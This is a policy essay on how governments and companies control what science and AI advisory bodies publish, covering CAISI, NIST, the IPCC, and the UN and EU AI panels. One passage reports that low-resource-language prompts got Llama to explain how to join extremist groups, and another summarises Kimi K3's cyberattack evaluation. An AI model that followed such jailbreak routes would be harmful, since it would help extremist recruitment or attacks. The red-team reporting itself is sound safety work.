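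In 2013 the scientists' union surveyed its federal members, and about 4,000 responded. Ninety percent felt they could not speak freely to the media about their work, and 24 percent said someone had asked them to leave out or alter information for non-scientific reasons. Scientists with grievances were probably more likely to answer, but the 24 percent still amounts to nearly a thousand people.

The same year, the advocacy group Democracy Watch and a University of Victoria law clinic complained to the Information Commissioner, Suzanne Legault, who enforces Canada's access to information law. She investigated seven federal institutions and concluded in February 2018 that the complaint was well founded. By then Harper had been out of office for more than two years, and the new government had replaced the communications policy. Her finding also could not give any scientist permission to speak,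 because the law gives people a right to records but not to interviews.

The replacement rules gave scientists more protection than a ministerial promise would have. In December 2016 the union and the government agreed to put a right to speak about science and one's own research into collective agreements, and a model scientific integrity policy for departments followed in 2018. A scientist can take a breach of a collective agreement to an independent labour board. The right does not cover criticism of policy, and staff must still follow the public service's ethics code. When the union repeated its survey in 2017, 53 percent still felt unable to speak freely, a large improvement on the earlier result.

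### From scientific integrity to "gold standard science"

American policies on scientific integrity also began with a dispute over what staff could say in public. In 2006 James Hansen, NASA's leading climate scientist, complained that press officers were screening his lectures and interviews after he called for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. NASA changed its policy to let scientists give personal views if they labelled them as such.

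President Obama extended the effort across the government in 2009, and his science adviser, John Holdren, issued guidance in December 2010. It allowed scientists to talk to the media about their work after coordinating with their supervisor and press office, and barred press officers from directing them to alter findings. The rule for advisory committees was stronger. Agencies had to treat a committee's report as the committee's own findings and could not revise it, unless they had agreed otherwise in advance. The guidance created no right enforceable in court. The Biden administration later had agencies strengthen their policies.

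On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed the order "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It listed nine qualities that government science should have, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty and freedom from conflicts of interest, and told agencies to protect employees from efforts to deter alternative scientific opinions. But it also replaced the scientific integrity policies that agencies had adopted under Biden with those of January 2021 until the agencies wrote new ones.

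Enforcement is the order's weak point. Each agency head chooses a senior appointee to handle alleged violations and correct the science, so if a scientist contradicts the agency head's policy, the head's own subordinate may decide whether her work met the standard. The 2010 rule protecting committee reports from revision probably survived, since it predates the Biden policies, but it applies only after a committee has produced a report.

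### The vaccine committee and the National Science Board

Seventeen days after the order, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends who should receive which vaccines. He accused the committee of persistent conflicts of interest and noted that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. Kennedy did not cite any public statement by the members, so no rule on speech gave them grounds to contest the dismissals.

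The dismissed members could still speak publicly, and a week later they published a joint article in the medical journal *JAMA* criticising their dismissal. But they could no longer vote, and ACIP's votes have more effect than most advice. Insurers generally have to cover the vaccines it recommends once the government adopts the recommendation, and the committee decides which vaccines a federal programme provides free to poorer children. In December 2025 Kennedy's appointees voted to end the recommendation that every newborn receive the hepatitis B vaccine, leaving the choice to parents and doctors when the mother tests negative.

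The National Science Board had more formal independence. Congress created it in 1950 to oversee the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, and to advise both the president and Congress. Its members serve staggered six-year terms. In May 2025 one member, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, resigned in protest, saying that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency were overriding the foundation's expert review of grants. The White House was also trying to cut the foundation's $9 billion budget by more than half, but Congress refused.

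On 24 April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board. The email thanked them for their service and gave no reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics blast Trump's purge of National Science Board* (2026). Yolanda Gil, a dismissed member, told AP for *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026) that the board was due to meet the following week and was finishing a report on the state of American science. The White House may not have known or cared about the report, so the timing does not show that it wanted to stop it. The budget dispute offers a simpler motive. Keivan Stassun, another dismissed member, expected that the cuts would now be easier to make.

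The White House later explained the dismissals on constitutional grounds, citing *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), in which the Supreme Court limited the power of officials whom the Senate has not confirmed. Board members approve major grants, and since 2012 they have not needed Senate confirmation. The concern is reasonable, but dismissing the members does not address it, because replacements appointed the same way would have the same defect. Jeff Powell, a Duke University law professor, told NPR that there was "a puzzling disconnect" between the explanation and the dismissals (*Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack*, 2026). The White House could instead have asked Congress to restore confirmation or to limit the board to giving advice.

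In June two House Democrats, Ro Khanna and Haley Stevens, wrote to the foundation and the White House demanding an explanation, according to IANS's *China gains edge as Trump sacks science board, Democrats warn* (2026). Later that month *Trump v. Slaughter* made a lawsuit by the former members harder to win.

### Did a written right to speak protect anyone from dismissal?

In these disputes, a written right to speak never kept an adviser in post when the executive wanted to remove them. Nutt had such a right when Johnson dismissed him. The American rules on committee reports did not help the ACIP members, because Kennedy replaced them without changing the rules.

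A right to speak also protects advisers only if the executive admits why it dismissed them. Johnson said he objected to Nutt's criticism, so the public could judge his reason against the code. Kennedy instead cited conflicts of interest, and the White House cited the Constitution. A dismissed member who suspected punishment for her views would have had to prove it, and neither the British rules nor the American guidance provides a tribunal to hear the claim.

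No Home Secretary dismissed either of the next two chairs, Les Iversen and Bowden-Jones, and ministers tolerated advice they rejected. The British rules probably deserve some credit, because ministers who have promised in writing to respect dissent do themselves more political damage by punishing it. But the five resignations in 2009 had already shown ministers that punishing dissent was damaging. Vetting would also have produced the same calm by keeping likely critics out.

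The Canadian scientists got an enforceable right because they were employees with a union. Unpaid experts who serve 30 days a year have no comparable bargaining power, apart from the threat to resign together.

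## What has happened to the statements of government AI bodies?

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing unit, is the best publicly documented case of an executive controlling what an AI body publishes. Its staff are officials, so they are more like Canada's fisheries scientists than the members of Britain's drugs council, who are outside advisers. The department created the unit in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, and no statute guarantees it the right to publish. The events of 2026 show how an executive can control its own testers' findings, but they are weaker evidence of how governments treat outside advisers.

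### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead CAISI, then replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. But according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, Burns was already running the unit when the White House asked him to resign.

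Both versions rely on unnamed sources. Some officials told the Journal they blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions. Burns had published nothing as director, so the White House was not punishing him for a finding. But his successor had reason to think the job depended on the White House's goodwill.

That successor was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. Representative Ro Khanna later described Fall as "ousted", citing press reports, but no public evidence connects his departure to CAISI's reports. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent director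 in November.

### The May announcement and the June order

In May CAISI, a Commerce Department unit, announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. White House officials told it to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI security, according to people who spoke anonymously to the Journal. The announcement didn't include test findings, so the removal was more likely meant to keep CAISI from appearing to have the testing job before the president had assigned it than to hide findings.

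*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order President Trump signed on 2 June, does not mention CAISI or require anyone to stop publishing, according to its text in the Federal Register. It creates a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary. Officials are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for informing the public. It covers only cyber abilities, so it gives no reason to withhold results on other subjects, such as chemistry or propaganda.

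A week later the Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. No one has made a written instruction public. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and said the administration was working closely together, but she did not address the halt. CAISI continued to test models for the government.

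### What CAISI published after the halt

On 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported halt, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Six days later, CAISI and Britain's testing unit, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Either officials had relaxed the instruction by then or it had never covered Chinese models.

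The two publications included American models only for comparison. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then seven months old. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, which were unnamed. In late 2024 the same unit, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had published results for new, named models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

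The June order cannot fully explain that change, because the publications that Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised in his letter to the White House that month were already about Chinese models. Budd (2026) accepted that some security concerns were real and asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, raised a narrower omission in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August. He wrote that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study this and publish the results "as appropriate". The key findings on GLM-5.2 cover the model's abilities and safeguards but not censorship. CAISI may have lacked the staff for this work, or officials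 may have held the results back.

Khanna also asked for the specific justification for removing the directors, deleting the announcement and blocking assessments, and set a deadline of 1 September. In November the White House still did not answer a reporter's specific questions about the unit.

### Who do the testers answer to?

On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI became CAISSI as a result. The new name did not itself change the unit's powers, but its chain of command was changing at about the same time.

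According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Information, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the unit six months earlier, in about April. If so, Cairncross was already helping to manage CAISI when he reportedly told it to stop publishing, and the instruction came from within its own chain of command.

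On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* added that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. AP's sources were two former government officials who feared repercussions for current staff. An informal arrangement may leave no public document showing who approved or stopped a report.

AP also wrote that the unit had stopped publishing its research. This is too sweeping for 2026 as a whole, given the July assessments, but it may be accurate for the autumn. One joint project did come out in October, when Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISSI, and reported results for roughly 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A private partner may be able to publish when the government unit can't, but it has commercial reasons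 for choosing what to release.

Cairncross then lost his job, which MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* attributed to widespread technology outages and a change in cybersecurity priorities, not to CAISSI. On 23 November a White House official said that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would fill the post until the Senate confirmed a successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. If Cairncross's role at CAISSI passed to Clayton, the director of national intelligence now helps to supervise the government's civilian AI testers.

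### Dangerous findings or muted ones?

The security officials have a reasonable case. A detailed report on a model that can break into networks shows attackers which model to use and which safeguards fail. American developers also submit unreleased models voluntarily and may stop if the government publishes what it finds. The June order promises them confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for this reason. Some people told AP that moving CAISSI closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money. Its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

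But the Kimi K3 assessment suggests that testers can report a dangerous ability without helping anyone use it. It reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and that it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, but it did not include the attacks themselves. Officials allowed this disclosure for a model whose weights anyone would soon be able to download and run, so security alone can't easily explain why the public could not have a similar summary of an American model that runs only on its developer's servers. The stronger reason there is confidentiality, which protects a company.

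There is little evidence for critics' fear that officials will soften or bury findings to please the industry. OpenAI argued publicly for a stronger CAISI, and no one has identified any finding that officials altered. The Journal's sources described something closer to a fight over authority, in which some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Such a fight would explain the deleted announcement better than secrecy or deference to industry.

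Security concerns probably explain part of the June halt. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A security agency has little reason to test for those risks, and if it did, it would tend to classify the results.

### The NIST study that never came out

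The government had already withheld AI findings in 2025. In October 2024, at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, NIST and the testing company Humane Intelligence had researchers attack AI systems to find their faults, an exercise known as red-teaming. Over two days the researchers found 139 ways to make the systems misbehave, according to MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025). The systems included Meta's language model Llama. One participant said that prompts in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi and Telugu worked especially well at getting Llama to explain how to join extremist groups.

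The participants also used the exercise to try out NIST's guidance on AI risks, and found some of its categories too vague to apply. NIST finished the report near the end of the Biden administration and did not publish it after Trump took office.

The reason remains uncertain. Participants speculated that the new administration disliked work it associated with diversity policy, or that it cared more about weapons risks and good relations with technology companies. But Wired, which first reported the story, quoted a source inside NIST who said that publishing papers had become hard even under Biden. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar testing event, so the administration did not object to red-teaming in general. It did want NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework, and misinformation was one of the things the teams had tested for.

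The report could not be published without approval, so nobody needed to ban it. The public learned of it because outsiders had taken part and could talk about it. Alice Qian Zhang, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, said under her own name that publication would have helped people see how NIST's guidance works in practice.

### Two advisory boards without members

The Department of Homeland Security formed a board on AI safety in April 2024 to advise on threats to power grids, pipelines and other essential services. TRT World listed the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the board's 22 members, who also included academics and politicians. That November, the department published a framework, developed with the board, on who should be responsible for what when AI runs critical infrastructure.

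In January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of the Department of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, ended the membership of all the department's advisory committees. In his memo, he cited eliminating the misuse of resources. The dismissals covered every committee, so they were not a response to anything the AI board had said. The public still lost at least one report, because another of the dismissed boards was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies.

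The National AI Advisory Committee has better statutory protection. Congress created it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and required it to report to both Congress and the president. The act also exempted it from the rule that committees lapse after two years, so the president cannot abolish it by letting its charter expire. But the Commerce Secretary appoints the members, and the first members' three-year terms began in April 2022. The committee drafted advice for the incoming administration in January 2025 and appears to have been dormant since. A committee without members cannot report to Congress as the statute requires. The privacy board had the same problem when it lost its quorum.

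### Who will release the PCAST report on AI risk?

PCAST's report on AI risk is the main outside advice now on its way to the White House. The White House told AP that Trump had commissioned the report through the Super Intelligence Force.

No published rule specifies who decides when the PCAST report comes out or in what form. The Advisory Committee Act's openness rules would apply if the full council adopted the report, but they do not stop the White House from asking for changes beforehand. If a subgroup sent its findings straight to the Super Intelligence Force, the government could argue that there was no council report to release.

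Kratsios co-chairs PCAST, so he may influence both what the government's testers publish and what its outside advisers conclude. His co-chair, David Sacks, warned in June that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. A PCAST member who thought the final text too mild could say so publicly, but she would risk losing her seat.

PCAST has published unwelcome reports before. In September 2016 it found that several kinds of forensic evidence, including bite marks, lacked adequate scientific support. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said that the Justice Department would not adopt its recommendations on the use of such evidence in court, but they were public. President Obama had asked for the study and did not block it, so the case does not show that members could have published the report over a president's objection.

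### New York's task force and the missing list

New York City's experience from 2018 to 2019 shows that advisers can be free to speak and still have little to report. In 2017, council member James Vacca proposed requiring city agencies to publish the source code of the algorithms they used to make decisions about residents. The council instead passed Local Law 49 of 2018, which created a task force to recommend how the city should oversee such systems. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed its members, who included officials, academics and advocates.

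The law let agencies withhold information from the task force if disclosing it would reveal trade secrets, interfere with policing or break another law. In April 2019 two members, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University and Solon Barocas of Cornell, told a council hearing that the city had not given them details of the systems it used. They had therefore spent a year discussing how to regulate algorithms in general.

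City officials had some reason for caution, since vendor contracts and police methods can involve real secrets. But a list of which agencies use algorithms, and for what, reveals far less than the source code Vacca had wanted. The city could have supplied the list while disputing requests for more sensitive information.

Nobody dismissed Stoyanovich or Barocas for complaining. The task force's report appeared in November 2019 with general principles and few concrete examples, and de Blasio created a post to manage the city's algorithms. In December the AI Now Institute, a research group whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker had sat on the task force, published a shadow report edited by Rashida Richardson. Its contributors could recommend much more specific rules because they did not have to agree on a text with city officials, but they had no more access to the systems than the task force did.

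## Who has the last word on what international and European AI panels publish?

No single government controls an international panel, so none can hold back its findings alone, the way NIST held back its red-teaming study. Governments can still agree to approve a panel's text before it is published, as the members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) do. The governments that set up the international AI panels chose not to. The European Union's AI experts write their own opinions, but the European Commission publishes those opinions and decides how to respond to the experts' warnings.

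### How governments approve a climate summary

The IPCC is an organisation of 195 governments that has reviewed climate research since 1988. Volunteer scientists write its reports, each of which has a short summary for policymakers. Under the procedures that the IPCC (2013) adopted, governments *accept* the chapters by agreeing that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing every line. To *approve* the summary, delegates go through it line by line, with the scientists present, until they agree.

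The scientists who co-chair an IPCC working group draft its summary, and governments comment in writing before the meeting. Delegates try to reach consensus, so one persistent country can hold up a sentence for hours. Under IPCC principles, governments that still disagree must explain their views and can have them recorded.

The formal rule requires only that delegates consult the lead authors to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. In practice the authors have more power. The Quaker United Nations Office, which observes the meetings, says authors can refuse a government's change if it misleads or compromises the science. This makes it hard for a delegate to insert a false sentence. But authors have less ground for refusing a cut, because a summary that omits a true finding does not contradict the chapters.

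The best-known change of wording happened in Madrid in November 1995. The draft summary described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a strong conclusion, and participants recalled considering more than 20 adjectives before settling on "discernible". That word is weaker, since an influence can be detectable and still small, but it may also have been more accurate. Researchers had matched the observed pattern of warming to the pattern climate models predicted, which was better evidence that humans were affecting the climate than of how large their effect was.

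Ben Santer, who led the chapter behind that sentence, revised the chapter after the meeting to fit the summary. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz alleged in *The Wall Street Journal* that the authors had deleted expressions of doubt. The IPCC's leaders replied that the rules allowed the revision, but it had still changed a scientific chapter to match a text that governments had negotiated. Under the current rules, according to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), authors may change an accepted chapter only to correct minor errors or to match the summary, and they must list the changes in writing.

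Governments have also used approval to remove material. In Berlin in April 2014, they approved the summary of an IPCC report only after cutting charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, partly because some feared the groupings would affect the climate treaty talks. The charts stayed in the longer report, where fewer policymakers would see them.

### The *International AI Safety Report*

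The *International AI Safety Report* also summarises research for governments, but no government approves its text. Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the work, and he has ultimate responsibility for the content.

About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated members to the report's advisory panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members* lists those who advised on the first edition. Many were officials, including the chief scientific adviser in Britain's science department and a director general in Türkiye's industry ministry, but Spain's nominee, Nuria Oliver, directed a research institute. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide which comments to adopt, and officials have no vote to overrule them.

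The experts can record disagreements. The May 2024 interim edition included one expert's objection that its language made humanity's outlook seem bleak no matter what people did.

A government can also refuse to support the finished report. In February 2026 Bengio confirmed to *Time* that the United States, which had backed the first full edition, had declined to back the second. The report came out anyway. If publication had required consensus, the American refusal could have blocked the report or forced changes to it.

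The British government has a different kind of influence. It funds the report, and its testing unit, UK AISI, provides the secretariat, so the staff who organise the drafts work for a government with its own AI policy to defend. The science department published the first full edition in its own research series. No one has shown that a minister altered a finding, but the writers' discretion depends on commitments among the participants rather than a treaty or statute, and Britain could end the work by declining to fund the next edition.

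### The UN panel and its first report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer legal basis. The General Assembly resolution that created it gives no government or UN office the power to approve its reports. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

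Governments disagreed over whether they should have any influence on the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recounts the dispute in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on its administration and governance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. They compromised on a vague resolution that left the panel to work out its own rules of procedure.

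The United States opposed the panel altogether. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members, two of them American, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat said her government would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and objected to how the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer.

The Assembly has more control over the panel's subject matter than over the text of its reports. Reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe what a law might achieve but should not tell governments to pass it. The panel is also not allowed to cover military AI. Its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and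 biological threats.

Within those limits, the panel published findings that powerful governments may dislike. Its report, released in July 2026, about four months after the members first met, estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. It warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", and it describes existing governance rules as fragmented and insufficient.

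The ban on prescribing policy is hard to apply. In one passage the panel calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". That is close to a recommendation, and it favours the UN, whose technology office coordinates the panel's secretariat, though the panel may have just thought the platform was a good idea. To protect the panel's independence, the three people who helped with drafting and editing answered to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administration.

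*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls for a clearer separation between the panel's scientific work and the secretariat. It also criticizes the panel for naming its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and for not publishing members' individual interests. Dignum sat on the earlier UN body that proposed the panel.

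Their best point is that the panel is supposed to document where scientists disagree, but it presents its report as a "broad consensus" that no member need endorse in full. The report does list questions that research has not settled, such as how AI will affect employment. But readers cannot tell whether 39 members agreed with a sentence or 25, or what the others thought.

### What may UN panel members say for themselves?

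Panel members are UN "experts on mission", and the UN's *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) apply to them. They promise not to take instructions from any government. Their personal views "remain inviolable", but they must avoid any public statement that may reflect badly on their independence or impartiality. Under the official commentary, the UN judges which statements break this rule.

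A member can give an interview without asking anyone, so this is not prior clearance. But it is as vague as the trust clause in the British Principles of 2010, and it lacks the Principles' promise that advisers may deal with the media independently. So far the UN seems to want members to speak, since it offered journalists interviews with them at the report's launch.

The rule on unpublished information is much stricter. Outside the normal course of their duties, members need authorisation to disclose it from whoever appointed them, which for this panel is the General Assembly. On a literal reading, a member would need a decision by that 193-state body to reveal a paragraph that colleagues had cut. The restriction still applies after members leave the panel.

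The commentary also allows "the Secretary-General or the appointing authority" to end an expert's assignment. The Assembly appointed the members, so it seems the natural body to remove one, but the wording, which no one has tested, might let the Secretary-General act alone.

### How the EU's experts raise an alarm

The EU's scientific panel is closer to the body that appoints it than the UN panel is, because it helps the Commission enforce the AI Act. The Commission appointed the 60-member panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under the European Commission's regulation, members serve renewable two-year terms and must declare their interests publicly.

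The Commission can dismiss panel members for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality. The regulation does not list an unwelcome opinion as a ground for dismissal, so they have more protection than an American adviser whom the president can remove at will. But the Commission decides whether to renew their terms and, after consulting the chair, chooses who works on each task. It could therefore pass over a critic. The panel votes on its own rules of procedure, but only on a proposal from the Commission's secretariat.

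The experts sign a declaration that they will not reveal confidential information from their work. The regulation neither forbids them from using public evidence to criticise the Commission or a developer nor gives them a right to do so. The secretariat can still withhold the panel's opinions to protect "strategic interests".

The panel's most distinctive power is the *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the Commission's AI Office that a general-purpose model may pose a serious risk across the EU. If some members suspect, for example, that a new model can help criminals attack hospital networks, they can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. However, the Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

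To get a developer's internal test results, the panel needs an officially appointed rapporteur to request them with the support of a third of its members (20 people). The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it approves the request, only the rapporteur and two contributors may read what the developer sends.

The alert needs 31 votes, a majority of all members, so the panel could not issue one if only 30 thought the model was dangerous. At least 28 of the experts voting for an alert would have to rely on colleagues' accounts of the confidential evidence. The high threshold protects developers from a false alarm by a few experts, but it makes a warning harder to issue when the evidence is new and experts are divided.

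The AI Office has two weeks to act on a complete alert. It can demand documents, have the model evaluated, require the developer to make changes, or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. The regulation requires the office to give reasons for refusing a request for information, but not for closing an alert. It also does not mention alerts by name among the documents that the secretariat must publish, so the public might never learn that 31 experts had warned about a model. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had pressed for public transparency about the AI Office's decisions in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024).

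### Comparing the four

| Body | Who approves the text? | Is dissent recorded? | May members speak for themselves? | Who can remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments approve the summary and accept the chapters | Governments can ask to record their views, and chapters describe competing scientific ones | Yes, as scientists but not in the IPCC's name | The scientific bureau chooses authors, and governments elect the chair |
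| *International AI Safety Report* | The chair and writers | Yes, in the interim edition | Yes, most have outside posts | Britain commissioned the chair |
| UN panel | The panel | Not by member | Yes, within UN conduct rules | The General Assembly, and possibly the Secretary-General |
| EU panel | The panel, but the Commission publishes | The regulation has no rule on this | The regulation bars only confidential disclosures | The Commission, on listed grounds |

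Governments that cannot change a report may be able to replace the person who leads the next one. In April 2002 the IPCC's members replaced their chair, the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson, with Rajendra Pachauri by 76 votes to 49. The Bush administration had backed Pachauri. A year earlier, an ExxonMobil lobbyist had asked the White House whether it could have Watson replaced. Many developing countries also wanted a chair from a developing country, so the lobbying does not explain the whole result.

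The UN panel faces a broader version of this risk because its members know that the governments reading their second annual report may soon vote on whether the panel continues. That report will inform a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to Mila, Bengio's research institute. The General Assembly can then decide whether to continue the panel's mandate when it reviews its agreement on digital cooperation, also due in 2027.

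### Should governments approve the findings?

The main argument for government approval is that a minister who has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few professors. QUNO notes that people increasingly use IPCC reports to hold governments to account, and this works better when the government has agreed to the text. Oweke adds that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments may produce findings that policymakers consider irrelevant.

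But approving a report commits governments to less than defenders of approval hope. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, and the United States said its approval did not mean it endorsed the findings. That December, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. Approval may have limited the dispute to that choice of wording.

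The main drawback is that negotiation can weaken the text. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how governments including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the message of a 2023 summary during a week of negotiation. It relies on the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, the only media outlet allowed in the room. Authors may also soften a draft beforehand because they expect objections, and no observer would see that happen. Governments also have unequal influence over the result. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) documents uneven participation in both writing and approving the summaries.

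Some disputes concern legal or financial consequences more than science. Bomzan (2022), in *IPCC*, reports that governments and authors spent much of a two-week session in February 2022 on a few contentious issues in a 35-page summary. One was the phrase "losses and damages", which resembles the name of the treaty talks on whether rich countries should help pay for climate harm.

Requiring government approval of reports would suit AI worse than climate. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, while the UN panel wrote its report in a few months because the technology was changing so quickly. The countries that host the leading AI developers would also have the most reason to object. The panel's warning about concentrated AI power would have needed agreement from both the United States and China, and would probably have been much milder, if it appeared at all. Without an approval requirement,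 the American government could not remove the warning, though it can still ignore it.

Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise in which a council of governments could amend the text by a two-thirds vote. No single country could block a finding, and dissents would be noted so that readers could see who had objected. But a large enough majority could overrule the scientists. The 134 countries in Oweke's bloc make up 69 percent of the UN's members, so if the council had the same balance as the General Assembly, they could change the text without any other country's support. The climate authors' power to refuse misleading changes would matter more under majority voting than it does under consensus.

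## What may members of company-appointed boards and outside evaluators say?

In the United States, a company can restrict its advisers' speech more than the government can, because the First Amendment binds only the government. The limits on what a company's advisers may say come from company law and any contract they signed. Those contracts are usually private, so outsiders tend to learn the terms only after a dispute or when an evaluator insists on publishing them.

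### What a company can put in its terms

Company directors owe *fiduciary duties*, which are legal duties to act with care and to put the company's interests ahead of their own. American courts treat keeping board discussions confidential as part of the second duty. No general rule requires directors to get management's approval before publishing an article, and management cannot dismiss them. That is up to the shareholders or, in many nonprofits, the other directors. But a director who published board papers, or disparaged the company to help a competitor, could be sued.

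A member of a company's advisory council is not a director, and their duties come mainly from their contract, which almost always includes a duty of confidentiality. Trade secret law adds another duty, since someone who learns a secret after promising to keep it can be liable for revealing it.

A non-disparagement clause can stop former members from criticising the company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI released former staff from the clause. A company can ask an unpaid adviser for the same promise, and if the clause is secret, the public cannot tell whether a former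 member is silent because of it or because they have no complaints.

### What no contract can forbid

A private contract does not excuse an adviser from answering a valid subpoena from a court or a congressional committee. Contracts usually allow her to comply and require only that she notify the company first, so that it can try to keep its secrets out of the public record. If she testifies voluntarily and reveals confidential material, the company may be able to sue her. Committees therefore sometimes issue a "friendly" subpoena to a witness who wants to talk but needs legal protection.

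A contract cannot stop an adviser from reporting some kinds of wrongdoing to regulators. The SEC forbids anyone to impede an individual from reporting a possible breach of securities law to it, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule also protects people who are not employees. In January 2024 a J.P. Morgan brokerage firm agreed to pay $18 million for asking clients to sign agreements that discouraged them from approaching the SEC. So an adviser could tell the SEC that an AI company had misled investors about a safety test. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects any individual from trade secret claims for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

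Both rules apply only to suspected violations, and much of what worries AI advisers is legal. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, also protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting such a danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and may not retaliate against an employee who does.

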